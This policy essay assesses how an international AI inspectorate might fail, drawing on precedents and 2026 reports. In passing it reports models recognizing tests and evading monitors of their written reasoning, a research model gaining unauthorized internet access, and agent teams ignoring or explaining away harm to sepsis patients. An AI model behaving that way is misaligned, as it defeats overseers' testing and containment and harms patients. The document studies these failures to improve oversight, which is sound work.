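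Feedback would be weak partly because a model can react to being tested. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium without changing it, but a language model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on two models the company released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. From this, Mowshowitz predicts that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Inspectors would have a problem well before then, because they could not tell which good results came from tests the model had recognized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence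 of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if member states took a year to agree on a set of tests, inspectors would be using them on models that could handle tasks ten times as long as those the negotiators had in mind.

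ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift equals a little over four months of progress. An inspectorate whose rule applied above a certain horizon might therefore impose it about four months too early or too late.

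### Departures and a pause at the AI companies

The AI companies offer some evidence of how people with this training behave under pressure. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

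Two resignations show that shared technical training doesn't stop everyone from seeing danger or speaking about it, though they can't establish what thousands of colleagues think. But when dissenters leave, the people who remain become more alike. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's other chair, urged safety-minded staff to quit. Their departures may put pressure on the companies, but would also remove some of their internal critics.

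An international body might hire many of those who left the companies. It would gain people who know how the companies work and are willing to criticize them. But its staff might also come to share a different outlook, and find it hard to conclude that any model was safe enough.

OpenAI offers a more encouraging example. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So a technical organization with commercial rivals can stop when something has plainly gone wrong. NASA could do that too, but it still kept accepting the risk from the shuttle's seals as the danger gradually grew.

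### When a passing score becomes the goal

The rest of this assessment assumes an inspectorate that tests the most capable models before release and employs almost only machine-learning researchers. A "high" likelihood means the failure would more likely than not appear within ten years, "moderate" means it is a serious possibility, and "low" means it would be a surprise. These are judgements based on the precedents, since nobody has measured how often such failures occur.

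Suppose the inspectorate starts with a reasonable set of tests for whether a model deceives its users, and governments write a passing score of 90 into law. Developers train their models to pass. Five years later every leading model scores above 95, and the director presents this to the member states as proof that AI has become safer. An inspector proposes studying how the models behave in ordinary offices, but nobody funds the study because it would not produce a score.

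This irrationality of rationalization is highly likely because staff can count test scores but not the disasters that didn't happen, and developers prefer a fixed target. The closest precedent is the IAEA before 1991, which treated correct accounts of declared nuclear material as evidence that states had no secret weapons programs. The early sign would be an annual report that lists how many models passed without estimating what the tests might have missed.

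### One certificate for every use

A general rule can also fail because people use the same model in different ways. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of agents, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's programs, by an average of 59 percentage points.

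On another task, running a news recommender, teams of the same model did only 3 points worse at keeping out misinformation. The two scores measure different things, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But an inspector who tested Mythos Preview alone, or tested a team only on the recommender, would have had no warning of the sepsis result. If the inspectorate certified the model on either test and a hospital then ran it as a team, patients could die because of bureaucratic universalism.

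The IMF made a similar mistake in Asia in 1997, when it prescribed policies that had suited other economies. An AI body is only moderately likely to do the same, because software works more consistently across countries than economic policy does. A flaw that inspectors find in Geneva will usually be present in Nairobi too. It would be a warning sign if their reports on a hospital system, a bank's agents and a school tutor started to look nearly identical.

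### When waivers become routine

Suppose the rules require four weeks of testing. A developer that needs to match a rival's launch asks for three, and the inspectorate agrees after a careful review because the new model differs little from the last. Nothing goes wrong. The next developer cites that decision, and two years later new inspectors think ten days is normal.

This is how NASA came to accept damaged seals before the Challenger accident. AI companies' safety thresholds are a more recent case to watch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released it. Seventy-five days later, the company published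 its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which both met the same threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's framework permits such releases if the safeguards are good enough, and the company announced each threshold openly, so present evidence does not justify calling this normalization of deviance. Still, a category that sounded alarming in September had become a familiar part of a release by November. OpenAI also decides internally whether the safeguards are good enough. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, senior management can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies typically include both conditions for halting development and plans for periodic revision. Because a developer may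 change its rules for good reasons, an outsider may struggle to tell whether a revision is sensible or merely convenient.

This failure is very likely in the inspectorate. Seventy-five days is about the average interval between shuttle flights before the accident, but inspectors would deal with several developers at once, so exceptions would accumulate faster than they did at NASA. The warning sign is a request that relies on earlier waivers and contains no new test results.

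### Warnings that never reach the right person

Insulation could lead an international AI inspectorate to dismiss a warning from outside. For example, a bank's security staff might notice an AI agent collecting passwords it doesn't need and try to report it, only to find that the inspectorate's online form accepts reports only from registered developers. If they sent a paper copy instead, a machine-learning researcher at the inspectorate might file it under "customer error" because the model had passed its tests.

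The Hugging Face breach suggests how knowledge from a neighbouring profession can go unused. The UN panel concluded that OpenAI's evaluation had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. OpenAI employs security specialists, so haste may explain this better than ignorance. But an organization can employ specialists and still neglect their knowledge, as the IMF did before 2008, when its macroeconomists undervalued its financial specialists.

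A secret joint laboratory would be highly likely to become insulated, because it would have no customers and few outside readers. The risk is moderate for an inspectorate, because developers would contest unfavourable findings and their rivals would contest favourable ones. One test is to ask managers to name the last conclusion they changed because of an outsider. If they can't think of one, important information probably isn't reaching them.

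### Controlling AI and spreading it

At the November summit in Barbados, where Guterres called for the new framework, participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most powerful AI under human control, and shared pools of computing power for poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Both aims are reasonable, but one organization might have trouble pursuing them together.

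In an international AI body, a control division could advise a government to restrict access to a large computing centre that an access division was helping to build. The closest precedent for this cultural contestation is the UN's divided policy in Bosnia. The IAEA also both promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities, and *International AI Institutions* asks whether an AI body should have a similar dual mandate.

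Contestation is unlikely in an inspectorate with a single task and a single profession, but likely in a body with both tasks. An early sign would be the body giving the same government contradictory advice within a few months.

### How many missed patients are acceptable?

The sepsis task also shows how an engineer can settle a question of values. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Srinivasan and colleagues asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Even a perfect one could treat only 14 patients within the budget, and half of those with sepsis would die. Reaching 95 percent meant catching 27 of the 28, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

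Better measurements would not remove this conflict. A rich hospital should spend the extra money for higher accuracy, but a poor one might save more lives by spending it on vaccines. If the inspectorate made 95 percent accuracy its technical standard for medical AI, it would be deciding how poor countries should divide their health budgets, though the officials responsible might sincerely believe they had only set an accuracy requirement.

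This kind of depoliticization is highly likely in all three types of body. Officials find it easier to defend a number than a judgement about whose risk matters more, and member states may be glad to avoid the argument. The closest precedent is the World Bank's treatment of land and cattle in Lesotho. A warning sign is a standard that comes with a margin of error but no account of who pays for it and who bears the remaining risk.

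### If AI agents do the staff's work

An inspectorate with too few experts would be tempted to use AI agents for much of its testing. OpenAI already has its strongest models continually test its containment. Srinivasan and colleagues' investigation of why the teams did worse gives a reason for caution.

Another AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to stay within their assigned part of the job and to ignore problems, explain them away or leave them to somebody else. Across five models, differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would act if alone fail to act in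 a group.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down what safety required of the whole system and to make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change anyone's work.

The same thing could easily happen in an inspectorate. One agent would check a model for cyber risks and another for biological risks, and each would pass its own part without checking whether the combination was dangerous. The evidence is limited, because the study used only Anthropic's models and its tasks deliberately set two goals against each other. The three behaviours also explained the gap much less clearly on the news recommender. People would also have to design the tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models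 to devise new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

### Reasons to expect better

Governments would watch an AI inspectorate more closely than they watch many international organizations. Few ministers outside southern Africa cared what the World Bank wrote about Lesotho's cattle, but every major power would read a report that its leading AI company had failed a test. This attention is an advantage when it corrects mistakes, but it can also become interference, which Lall linked to poor performance. A government could interfere to protect its leading AI company, for example.

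Feedback would also come faster than in development work. The World Bank may supervise a project for six years before anyone rates it, while users start finding faults in a new model on the day of its release. Outsiders already check much of the technical work. GPT-6.2's safety report includes findings by Britain's AI Security Institute, and ErnestScribbler was able to confirm METR's trend independently, but could not test for one possible bias because METR had not released the necessary data.

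These advantages apply mainly to common faults in public models. A rare catastrophe provides no feedback until it happens, and users never see a model that a developer keeps for itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarizes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

An international AI inspectorate needs its own machine-learning researchers. Diplomats can't judge whether a model is hiding an ability, and without specialists the inspectorate would have to believe whatever the companies said. This is the strongest defence of a closed circle of experts, but it doesn't require the researchers to also set the standards, grant the waivers and review their own results.

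Other failures would not be the staff's fault. If governments preferred self-regulation and denied inspectors access to the most powerful models, the inspectorate would miss problems even if its staff reasoned well.

### Design choices and what they cost

| Likely failure | Design choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores replace safety | Change the tests often, keep some secret, and pay a separate team to study models after release | Scores are hard to compare over time, and developers can't prepare |
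| One certificate covers every use | Certify a model for named uses, and test it as people will deploy it, including in teams | More tests, and delays for users with unusual needs |
| Waivers become routine | Let each waiver expire, publish the reasons, and have an office with no stake in release dates decide | Useful models arrive later, and some developers may try to avoid inspection |
| Outside warnings go unused | Accept reports from anyone, and let security and other specialists hold up a decision | Many poor reports, and slower decisions |
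| Divisions contradict each other | Put control and access to AI in separate organizations | Poorer countries have less reason to accept inspection |
| Value choices look like engineering | Have staff set out the options and who would bear the risk, and have member states choose the standard | Slow bargaining, and pressure to favour national companies |
| AI agents leave safety to one another | Make one named person responsible for the whole assessment | That person's mistakes affect everything |

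Secrecy makes several of these measures harder. Outsiders can't challenge a waiver if the evidence for it is confidential, but publishing the evidence might help someone misuse the model. States could give a small group of outside reviewers full access and the right to publish their conclusions without the technical details. Somebody would have to choose the reviewers, though, and governments would probably prefer people they already trusted.

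Member states' votes need limits too, because voting on each AI model would invite the same favouritism as voting on each health emergency. Member states could instead vote once a year on how much risk to accept and leave the staff to apply that standard. A year is a long time when AI abilities are growing so fast, so an emergency procedure would help, provided its decisions also expired.

Brookings advises the UN to use an existing organization instead of creating a new one. It estimates that even a modest initiative needs $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. An inspectorate that kept rewriting its tests would need far more. An existing organization would offer a steadier budget and experienced staff. But it would also bring its old routines, so its officials might start by asking which parts of AI fit their existing procedures.
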